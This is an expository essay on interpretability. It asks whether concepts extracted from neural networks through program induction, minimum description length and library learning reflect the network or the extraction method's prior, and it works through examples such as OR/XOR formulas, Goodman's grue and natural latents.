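# Whether Extracted Concepts Come from the Network or from the Extraction Method

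## Extracted concepts, the extraction method's prior and the agent's ontology

Some interpretability methods study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by replacing the network, or part of it, with something a person can read, such as a short program, a grammar, a state machine, a decision tree or a dictionary of features. The researcher then infers the network's concepts from this replacement. For example, if the program contains a step that checks whether brackets match, the researcher may conclude that the network has a concept of matching brackets.

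The replacement depends on both the system under study and the method used to extract it. The system, here called the agent, is usually a trained network but may be a person. The extractor is the whole method that turns observations of the agent into a program or a list of features. Every extractor has a set of basic operations (its primitive set), a measure of length and an order in which it tries candidates. Together these amount to a prior, which is a ranking of possible explanations that is in place before any data arrive. The researcher usually wants the agent's ontology, meaning the variables and distinctions that the agent's own processing uses, but the extractor returns an explanation that fitted the observations and also ranked high under its prior.

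### Searching for a program that fits

Program induction is the search for a program that reproduces a set of observations. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a drawing task. A program solves the task if it turns the input, a blank canvas, into the desired output, a picture of a large hexagon. The search needs a library of primitives, such as "move the pen", "unit line", a loop and some arithmetic, and a strategy for combining them. One solution is a loop that draws a line three units long and then turns by a sixth of a circle. To study an agent this way, a researcher records what the agent does on many inputs and looks for a program that does the same.

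An extraction method cannot choose a program by fit alone. A lookup table of every recorded input and its output always fits perfectly, and so do infinitely many programs that match the record but disagree on all other inputs. The method therefore also needs some way to rank the programs that fit.

### The two-part code

The minimum description length rule (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, ranks them by length. In the form that Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives it, the best explanation A of data D is the one that minimises

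L(A) + L(D given A),

where L(A) is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down, and L(D given A) is the number of bits it takes to write the data down with the explanation's help. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present this two-part code as a message. Alice wants to send Bob a set of labels, and Bob already has the inputs. She sends an explanation first, then whatever corrections Bob needs to recover the labels exactly. A lookup table makes the first part enormous and the second part empty. An explanation on which anything might happen does the reverse.

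One of Grünwald's examples illustrates the trade-off between the length of an explanation and the length of the data encoded with its help. Suppose Alice sends Bob 10,000 binary digits, about a fifth of which are ones, in no particular order. Sending them raw takes 10,000 bits. If she first tells Bob that about a fifth are ones, she can use a code that spends fewer bits on the more common digit, and the average falls to about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,220 bits in all. Stating the number of ones takes at most 14 bits and saves about 2,780 bits on the data, so the description that includes it is better by the MDL criterion.

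### Why a code is a prior

The rule is a form of Bayesian inference. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that Bob always knows where one ends, then the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1, which is called the Kraft inequality. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The values 2^(−length) can therefore serve as probabilities. An extractor that uses L(A) bits to encode explanation A acts as if A had prior probability 2^(−L(A)), and in the same way L(D given A) is −log₂ P(D given A).

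Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, run the derivation from the other end. Bayes's rule says that

P(A given D) = P(D given A) × P(A) / P(D).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log₂ P(A given D) = L(D given A) + L(A) + log₂ P(D).

The last term is the same for every explanation, so the explanation with the smallest total length also has the highest posterior probability.

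A rule for comparing two explanations follows at once. A beats B when L(A) + L(D given A) is smaller than L(B) + L(D given B), which rearranges to

L(B) − L(A) > L(D given A) − L(D given B).

Explanation A is preferred when it gains more from being shorter than it loses from fitting the data worse. Each bit of length changes the odds by a factor of two, so an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and the rival is preferred only if the data favour it by more than that. When both explanations fit equally well, the right-hand side is zero and the shorter one is preferred.

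MDL in this form only partly matches Bayesian inference, because it returns the single most probable explanation, while a Bayesian who wants to predict averages over all of them. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, where the first hypothesis has probability 2/3 and the second has probability 1/3. The most probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the best prediction, which averages over both hypotheses, is 4/9. Grünwald and Roos (2019) add in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the Bayesian construction is only one of several ways to build an MDL criterion, and that the oldest, the two-part code, remains important in practice.

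The more serious problem is where L(A) comes from. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Vitányi and Li describe MDL as replacing an unknown prior that depends on the phenomenon with a fixed one that depends on the coding. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about codes for network weights, where the choice of prior in effect sets the inductive bias of the whole objective. Grünwald does describe a refined MDL that avoids the problem for a finite set of well-behaved statistical models, because it no longer encodes individual hypotheses. An extractor meant to produce one particular program cannot use this approach, because it has to assign that program a code length, which depends on the language.

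Grünwald also insists that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. This seems right as a defence of MDL in statistics. It also means that an extracted program being short is not, by itself, evidence that the agent runs it.

There is still an argument that a short program is likely to match what the agent learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite studies in which people and neural networks learn and generalise in ways consistent with compression. The principles a researcher uses to describe a task briefly may therefore resemble those by which the agent learned it. But this argument is strong only if "short" means the same thing for the researcher's program and the network. Training favours whatever is easy to reach in the network's weights, which may not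 be short when written with a library of pen strokes and loops.

### Library learning

Some extractors also add new terms to the language they write programs in. Library learning finds fragments that recur across a collection of programs, names them and rewrites the programs using those names. The named fragments are what researchers are most tempted to call concepts.

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduce a tool called Stitch with a collection of three small programs. In ordinary notation they are:

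- 3 + ((2 + 4) × 2)
- for every x in a list, 3 + (4 × (3 + x))
- 2 × (3 + (x × (2 + 1)))

All three contain the shape 3 + (a × b), with different expressions in place of a and b. A fragment's compression score is roughly its size times the number of places where it is used. This fragment has three fixed symbols (3, + and ×) and occurs in three places, so it scores 9. The smaller fragment 3 + a has two fixed symbols and occurs in four places, twice in the second program, so it scores 8. A fragment scores well when it is general enough to recur but still specific enough to shorten the program each time it is used.

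The rough score ranks some useless candidates too highly. The whole third program is nine symbols long and occurs once, so it also scores 9, yet naming it saves nothing. Stitch therefore uses an exact score, which is the size of the collection before rewriting, minus its size afterwards, minus the size of the new definition. Suppose every symbol counts as one unit, including the placeholders a and b. Defining 3 + (a × b) then adds five units, and each of its three uses replaces three symbols with one name, for a net saving of one. Defining 3 + a adds three units, and each of its four uses saves one, so the net saving is also one. If placeholders count as zero, the larger fragment wins by three to two. The "concept" that the three programs share therefore depends on how placeholders are counted.

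*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the score that counts the programs containing a fragment instead of the places where the fragment occurs. With this variant, 3 + a drops to 6.

Compression can also miss the concept a person would choose. Wong and colleagues point out that a programmer working in the drawing domain would probably want a general polygon routine that takes the number of sides and their length. A compressing learner may instead learn a routine that draws only polygons with sides of length three, because that routine shortens the solutions to the tasks solved so far more than the general one would.

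Each addition to the library also changes the prior. In DreamCoder, the library-learning system that Wong and colleagues build on, a program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the library functions in it, so longer programs are less probable. When a fragment becomes a library function, every program that uses it becomes shorter and therefore more probable. The prior at the end of a run therefore depends on both the original primitives and the data.

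Stitch matches program fragments by how they are written. Bowers and colleagues give the example of doubling, which may appear as 2 × 8 in one program, 7 × 2 in another and a bit shift in a third. A person can see that all three are the same operation, but Stitch finds no common fragment unless a separate step first rewrites them in the same form.

### Same behaviour, different steps

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, even if they compute it differently. Sorting a list is the standard example. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Given 4, 1, 3, 2, it produces 4, then 1 4, then 1 3 4, then 1 2 3 4. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half and merges the results. It turns 4 1 into 1 4 and 3 2 into 2 3, then combines them. The two programs always give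 the same output, but merge sort produces the sorted half 2 3 along the way, and nothing in insertion sort corresponds to a sorted half.

Under the comparison rule above, MDL applied to inputs and outputs will select the shorter of the two procedures, since both fit perfectly. Some searches make this choice even earlier. A baseline model in the study by Hernandez Cano and colleagues enumerates programs in order of size and keeps only one shortest program from each group that behaves alike. This is a sensible way to save computation when solving tasks, but it discards the differences between procedures that matter for learning which steps an agent takes.

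Other observations, such as running time or intermediate states, can distinguish the procedures. Insertion sort's running time typically grows with the square of the list's length, much faster than merge sort's.

### Three senses of having a concept

Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that perform the same task. The input is two pairs of items, and the task is to determine whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The first circuit computes a verdict on each pair ("same" or "different") and then compares the verdicts. The second circuit also computes a verdict on the first pair, but it computes the final answer separately, directly from all four items. The circuits give the same answer for every input. Whether the second one has the concept "the first pair match" depends on what having a concept means.

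In the weakest sense, a system has a concept if some internal state carries information about it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review this notion across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy in *Use and usability*, and note that it is permissive enough for a person's heart rate to represent their excitement. The second circuit easily meets this standard, since one of its internal states carries its verdict on the first pair. Even the verdict on the second pair, which no part of the circuit computes, can be worked out from the first verdict and the final answer. Evidence of this kind comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Baker and colleagues argue that a probe's result also depends on the researcher's assumptions about which readouts the system could perform. For example, the retina's output contains the identity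 of the object in view, but a simple linear readout can't recover it.

A stronger sense of representation requires that the system use the information. Researchers test this by changing the internal state and observing the behaviour. The second circuit fails this test because nothing downstream depends on its result for the first pair, so overwriting that result doesn't change the answer. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) includes both requirements in its definition, under which part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction.

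*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a network trained on the board game Othello that passed both kinds of test. A probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When the experimenters altered the activations to flip a tile from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions about the next move changed.

Even when a representation causally affects behavior, it can still be unclear which concept it represents. Baker and colleagues give the frog as an example. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still disagree about exactly what the activity in that region represents.

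In the third and most demanding sense, the concept is one of the variables around which the agent organises its computation, which is what "ontology" means here. The verdict on each pair is such a variable in the first circuit but not in the second. Geiger and colleagues show that a sufficiently elaborate intervention, one that rewrites several of the second circuit's mechanisms at once, can still make it respond as though it had such a variable to set. They accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, but argue that not every true statement of this sort explains much.

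Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens in new circumstances. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child computes "same" for each pair and then compares the results, the child should be able to solve the task with arrows at once, because the same procedure works when arrows replace faces. Geiger and colleagues expect such predictions to succeed only where the proposed variables are native to how the system works. Evidence for the third sense therefore has to combine intervention with correct predictions about unfamiliar inputs or further learning, and even then it is a matter of degree.

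A program fitted only to inputs and outputs gives direct evidence for none of the three senses. It can suggest where to look.

### The question

Two comparisons help separate the agent's contribution to an extracted explanation from the extractor's. The first keeps the agent and changes the extractor's primitives, symbol penalties or search order. The second keeps the extractor and changes the agent. Each comparison shows which features of the output depend on the part that was changed, and some features will depend on both. For example, the fragment 3 + (a × b) disappears if the three programs have nothing in common, but it can also disappear if the extractor penalizes placeholders more heavily.

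The most informative change to an agent is one that keeps its behaviour the same. Suppose one agent sorts by insertion and another by merging, and the extractor has access only to the input and output lists. Both agents produce the same data, so the same search returns the same program for both. That program may be short and perfectly accurate, and may even describe one of the two agents step by step, but the researcher cannot tell from the program which one. An extractor with access to the agents' internal states could in principle return two different programs, and an experiment can check whether it does.

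## How the description language changes which explanation is shortest

An extractor that is given only lists and their sorted versions returns the sorting procedure that is shortest in its description language, so the result depends on the language. Merge sort takes few symbols in a language with a primitive that merges two sorted lists, and insertion sort takes few in a language with a primitive that inserts an item into a sorted list. A theorem from the 1960s seems to make this dependence harmless, because it limits how much the choice of language can change the length of the shortest description.

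### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s in a language U, written K_U(s), is the length of the shortest program in U that outputs s. A language is universal if, given a suitable interpreter, it can run the programs of every other language. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c for every string s.

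The proof uses an interpreter, a string i that makes U behave like V. Such a string exists because U is universal. In the notation of *Law without law* (2017), adapted slightly, V(p) = U(ip) for every program p. Putting i in front of the shortest program for s in V gives a program in U that outputs s, so K_U(s) is at most K_V(s) plus the length of i. An interpreter in the other direction gives the other half of the inequality, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

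The constant does not depend on s, so it matters less as strings get longer. If the interpreters take 2,000 bits and the shortest program for a string takes a billion, changing the language changes that length by at most 0.0002 per cent. But if two candidate explanations take 20 and 30 bits, the theorem allows either to be shorter in the other language. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* states the bound in terms of probability, where two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor that corresponds to the chance of guessing a compiler at random. For a 2,000-bit interpreter that chance is 2^(−2,000), so the bound excludes almost nothing.

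Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. Suppose a second computer outputs s when its input is 0. When its input starts with 1, it removes that 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This computer is also universal, and every old program needs only one extra bit, but the shortest program for s is one bit long.

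It therefore matters whether one chooses the sequence or the languages first. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if someone fixes two languages and then lets a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. If someone fixes the sequence and then picks the languages, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything". A researcher extracting a program is closer to the second situation, because they have a finite record of the agent's behaviour and can choose the language freely.

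The theorem does not cover languages that are not universal, such as formulas over a few logical operations, which many extractors use. A plain formula has to write out a missing operation at every use, so the added length grows with the number of uses. A language that allows definitions can define the operation once and then use its name.

### Two languages and one record

Suppose an agent takes two binary inputs, x and y, and gives one binary output. A researcher has recorded 00→0, 01→1 and 10→1, but has never seen the agent's response to 11. The only functions that fit this record are OR, which gives 1 for 11, and exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0.

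| Primitives | Shortest formula for OR | Shortest formula for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not | x or y (3 symbols) | (x or y) and not (x and y) (8 symbols) |
| and, xor | (x xor y) xor (x and y) (7 symbols) | x xor y (3 symbols) |

Brackets do not count, since writing each operation before its inputs, as in "or x y", makes them unnecessary.

MDL selects OR when the primitives are AND, OR and NOT, but XOR when they are AND and XOR. Both formulas fit the record perfectly, so the choice of primitives alone determines what the agent is said to compute for input 11. A researcher using the first set would report that the agent checks whether at least one input is on, while a researcher using the second would report that it checks whether the inputs differ.

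A difference of a few symbols also creates a strong preference. The and/or/not language has five symbols, counting x and y, so a code that treats them alike uses about 2.3 bits for each. OR is five symbols shorter than XOR in this language, which makes it 5⁵ = 3,125 times as probable before any data are seen. The and/xor language has four symbols at two bits each, and XOR is four symbols shorter than OR, which makes it 4⁴ = 256 times as probable. The three observations don't change either ratio.

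### What more behaviour can settle

Here the researcher can try 11. If the extractor accepts only programs that fit exactly, one observation eliminates one of the functions. If it allows corrections, as the two-part code does, overcoming the prior takes a few more observations. In the and/or/not language, the description of OR is about 11.6 bits shorter than that of XOR. If the agent computes XOR and each correction adds three bits, XOR gives the shorter total after four observations of 11. Enough data can overturn any finite preference in this way, as long as the explanations make different predictions.

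Behaviourally equivalent explanations never do. Suppose the researcher has now seen all four cases and knows that the agent computes XOR. There are at least two natural ways to do it:

- "either but not both": (x or y) and not (x and y)
- "exactly one alone": (x and not y) or (y and not x)

With "and", "or" and "not" as primitives, the either-but-not-both formula, (x or y) and not (x and y), takes eight symbols, not counting parentheses. The one-alone formula, (x and not y) or (y and not x), takes nine. The ranking reverses if the primitives are "or" and "but-not", where x but-not y is true when x is on and y is off. The one-alone formula becomes (x but-not y) or (y but-not x), which takes seven symbols. The either-but-not-both formula takes nine, because "x and y" has to be written as x but-not (x but-not y). The two formulas still agree on every input.

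Two equivalent explanations fit any record of inputs and outputs equally well, so the comparison depends only on their lengths. In the or/but-not language, the one-alone formula is two symbols, or four bits, shorter. The prior odds are therefore 16 to 1 in its favour, and they stay at 16 to 1 however many observations the researcher makes.

### Adding the agent's internal states to the data

A small neural network can implement either formula with two hidden units, whose values an experimenter can record.

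| Input | "Either" unit | "Both" unit | "x alone" unit | "y alone" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network with "either" and "both" units has the same hidden state for inputs 01 and 10, while one with "x alone" and "y alone" units has the same hidden state for 00 and 11. Relabelling the units can't turn one pattern into the other, so this difference between the networks doesn't depend on the researcher's notation.

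Once the record includes hidden units, the fit term is no longer equal for the two formulas. Suppose the network has "either" and "both" units, and the researcher uses the or/but-not language, whose prior favours the one-alone formula by four bits. The steps of the either-but-not-both formula already give the values of both hidden units, though the message needs one more bit to state which step goes with which unit. That bit raises the one-alone formula's advantage to five bits. But a message based on the one-alone formula has to include the hidden values separately, at two bits per input, or add steps that the output does not need. After three recorded inputs, the values take six bits, so the either-but-not-both formula gives the shorter message.

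Activations alone don't show whether the network uses a unit. The "both" unit might be a by-product that nothing downstream uses, like the unused verdict in one of Geiger and colleagues' circuits. An experimenter can test this with an intervention, presenting the input 01, which normally gives 1, and forcing the "both" unit on. The output changes to 0 if it depends on the unit as the formula describes, and stays at 1 if nothing uses the unit. Each such trial adds an input, a forced value and an output to the data, and explanations that agreed on all ordinary inputs can predict different outputs for these trials.

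The researcher must still decide which states to record and which step of a formula should correspond to each state. A record of the "both" unit's value also doesn't show how the network computed that value, so the choice between explanations of that computation again depends on the prior.

### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about language in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after t. These later emeralds correspond to the unseen input 11.

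Whether "green" or "grue" has the longer definition depends on which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, "grue" means green if examined before time t and blue otherwise, and "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", so "green" would have the longer definition and the one that mentions a time. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so neither length nor mention of a time is a reason to reject "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that this symmetry leaves no feature of grammar or meaning that separates the predicates fit for induction from the rest.

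Goodman's own answer was entrenchment: we rightly favour "green" because people have projected hypotheses about green things into the future far more often. This makes the choice depend on the history of a language, which may be acceptable for human science. For interpretability it seems to give the wrong answer, since the terms entrenched among researchers need not be the ones a network uses. (When the agent is a person, experimenters can try to infer the primitives from what that person finds easy to learn.)

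Norton (2006) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* that Goodman's argument works only if the two vocabularies are perfectly symmetrical. In ordinary cases they are not, because further facts distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction can use those facts. If someone rewrote all of science in grue-like terms, the symmetry could be perfect, but then there would be strong reason to think that the two versions describe the same facts in different notation. Norton compares this to gravitational potential, where adding the same constant everywhere changes the formula but not the motion of any planet.

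A tie between two extracted programs matters when the programs describe different networks. If they differ only in the names of their variables, there is nothing to decide between them. The either-but-not-both and one-alone formulas give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the hidden units show that they describe different networks. In that case there is a fact about which explanation is right, but it can't be determined from inputs and outputs alone.

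### Attempts to single out one language

Several writers have looked for a universal language that should be the standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines. It suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine, but says that this does not solve the problem.

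One could also require that the chosen machine and some simple reference machine can each emulate the other with a short compiler. This would exclude Müller's million-toss computer, because the ordinary computer can emulate it only with the whole string s as extra data. But as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out, we would still have to choose the reference machine.

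Müller tried to do without a reference machine by averaging over all of them. The million-toss computer needs one bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate it. If unnatural computers are generally hard to emulate, a random walk among computers should rarely reach them. Müller's walk starts at some universal computer, which receives random bits. After each bit, the computer treats the rest of its input as some computer or other would, and the walk moves to that one. Each computer's weight in the average would be the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

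Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal computers. One can build an endless chain in which each computer emulates a slightly modified copy of itself with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can move down the chain and never return. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable weights, but someone has to choose the set. No set is uniquely natural, because applying the same computable relabelling to every computer's outputs gives another set that works equally well. Müller argues from this that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. This wider conclusion is not a theorem, but I know of no natural candidate that escapes the relabelling problem.

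A more modest policy is to keep every universal language and trust only the results that hold in all of them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for its own predictions. An extractor's user could similarly vary the primitives and keep only the results that stay the same. In the OR/XOR example, this would preserve the three recorded cases but not the claim about 11. Under some conditions, different descriptions must share more than this, but universality alone does not guarantee it.

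The choice of universal language can matter less for prediction as data accumulate. When a universal prior predicts a computable sequence with no randomness in it, the number of wrong predictions is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, so prediction eventually works in any universal language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but that computable approximations to them do not always do so. This is a serious restriction because no real extractor can compute the ideal prior. Sterkenburg's chapter mentions that, for any two of these ideal predictors, there are also particular sequences on which their predictions never converge. All of these results are about prediction, and two languages can agree on every future output but still assign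 the shortest length to different procedures.

### Networks selected for short descriptions

Researchers can also use MDL to choose the network itself, which makes the effect of a code easier to see. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward. They minimised the length of the two-part code, with the network as the explanation. A genetic algorithm randomly changed a population of networks, for example by adding a unit or altering a weight, and kept those with shorter codes.

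The tasks were mostly artificial languages. In aⁿbⁿ, for example, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a network must count to predict where the string ends. With 500 training strings, the selected networks correctly predicted every predictable symbol for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, on strings longer than any in training. None of the standard recurrent networks that Lan and colleagues trained for comparison reached 100 per cent accuracy. The selected networks were also small enough for the researchers to trace by hand how they work and prove that they handle strings of any length.

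To isolate the effect of the objective, the researchers repeated the aⁿbⁿ search with other penalties. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. With MDL, the search found a network with one hidden unit and seven connections, which needed 0.258 bits per character on the test strings, the theoretical optimum. With L1, the network had six hidden units and 23 connections and needed 0.553 bits. With L2 it had six units and 33 connections, and with no penalty it grew to 126 units and 299 connections. The L2 and no-penalty networks both assigned zero probability to some symbols that occurred in the test strings, so their bits per character were infinite.

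The network for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ shows how a code can shape an agent's concepts. A person would probably count the a's and b's separately, then add the two counts. The selected network has a single counter, which moves one way for every symbol other than c and back for every c. An extractor with primitives for counting each letter might well return the two-counter program. That program would be consistent with the network's outputs but not with the hidden unit's values, which continue the same count from the a's into the b's.

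Which networks count as short depends on choices the researchers made to match their intuitions. A linear activation function takes no bits, a square takes two, a sigmoid four and a step function eight. Each weight is a fraction, written as a sign followed by codes for the numerator and denominator. The code for a whole number is a run of ones as long as its binary form, then a zero, then the binary form itself. Both 2/5 and 1/10 therefore take 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50000, takes 57. L1 and L2 instead penalize 0.02234 less than 1/10, because it is smaller.

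Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, prefer the fraction code because a tiny weight can hold a great deal of information in its digits, enough in principle to store memorised data, while barely adding to a penalty on size. They hand-built an LSTM, a standard type of network, that recognises aⁿbⁿ perfectly. This network was at an optimum under MDL but not under the usual training objectives, with or without L1 or L2. The best network they trained in the usual way first failed at n = 73.

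Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six tasks, including matching one kind of bracket (Dyck-1), matching two kinds (Dyck-2), nested sums and a small fragment of English. Each search began with a correct network already in the population, so the experiment tested whether the search would keep a correct solution under each objective, which is easier than finding one. The table gives the percentage by which the selected network's loss on the test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

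| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best on every task. When the search could change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.8 per cent of the optimum, although the other penalties did about as well on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also moved away from the correct networks on the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could apply it. They could not test MDL with gradient descent because the MDL score jumps as the weights change, leaving no slope to follow.

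The Dyck-2 result is less favourable to MDL than it looks in the table. The correct network took 579 bits to describe and 2,121.5 bits to encode the training data, while the selected network took 327 and 2,130.3. MDL therefore selected an approximate network over a correct one, because the approximate network took 252 fewer bits to describe and only about nine more to encode the data. If that nine-bit difference grows in proportion to the data, the training set would have to be nearly 30 times as large before the correct network had the lower total.

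Those description lengths also depend on the primitives. For Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues let the search use rounding down, remainders after division by three, and units that multiply their inputs, because the correct network used them. The search had the same primitives under every penalty, so the comparison between penalties is fair. But the code for fractions and the number of bits assigned to each part also stayed the same. A language without remainders would have to build them from other units, so the 579-bit network would have a longer description.

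## Theorems on when different descriptions must share the same concepts

Two languages can agree on every prediction and still favour different procedures. Some theorems nevertheless prove that different descriptions of the same data must share certain variables. These theorems require stronger assumptions than a universal language, namely that the descriptions make the same predictions and account for how separate parts of the data are related.

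### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a probabilistic model with an unobserved (latent) variable that explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. The two models give every pair of observations the same probability, but their latent variables may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

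Two conditions on a latent variable Λ settle the matter:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads a third of the time and the other half land heads two thirds of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 2,000 times. X₁ is the first batch of 1,000 tosses and X₂ is the second. The type of coin is very nearly a natural latent, because the batches are independent once we know the type, and we can almost certainly identify the type from either batch.

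If Alice's variable satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's determines Alice's. Redundancy means that Alice's variable equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Alice's variable, it must be independent of itself given Bob's. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Alice's variable takes exactly one value for each value of Bob's.

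Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ mediates between itself and X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. The same argument with a copy of X₂ shows that it must also be a function of X₂. So the guarantee holds for every mediating variable Bob could use if and only if Alice's variable is a natural latent. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label their values.

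Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. For example, let X₁ be a fair random bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. Alice can treat X₁ as the underlying variable and X₂ as its noisy copy, while Bob does the reverse. Their models predict the pairs equally well, but knowing Bob's variable leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. An exact natural latent exists only when a quantity that can be determined from either observable alone accounts for all of the dependence between them.

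### What the guarantee covers

The translation may work in only one direction. If Bob's variable is the full record of the first 1,000 tosses, it determines the type of coin, as the theorem requires, but Bob doesn't have to compute the type. So the theorem shows that an agent has a concept only in the weakest of the three senses, in which some state carries the information. If an extractor lists "type of coin" among Bob's variables, we need further evidence that Bob uses it.

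A recurrent network's predictions about the rest of a text depend on the part it has read only through its hidden state, so the hidden state is a mediator. If, under the network's own predictions, either half of a text reveals which language it is in, then by the theorem the hidden state must determine the language. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions can draw on stored activations from every earlier position. The mediator is that whole collection of activations, which may amount to a copy of the text, so the theorem implies little about how the network organises the information.

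In practice the two conditions hold only approximately, and a version of the theorem covers this case. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The error in the conclusion is at most the error in mediation, which is zero here, plus twice the error in redundancy. The coin's chance of heads therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation lowers this to 0.058 bits.

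These averages depend on which coins Carol is likely to meet. If a coin is nearly fair, knowing one batch leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The average uncertainty is small because only about 6 per cent of the coins have a chance of heads within 0.03 of one half. If most coins were nearly fair, "which side is more common" would no longer be a variable we could learn from either batch.

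### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many observables and many latent variables at once. It scores a description by how much of it one has to read to answer questions about parts of the data. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) explains the idea with three-word texts. A fair coin flip decides whether a text's topic is animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A text contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word.

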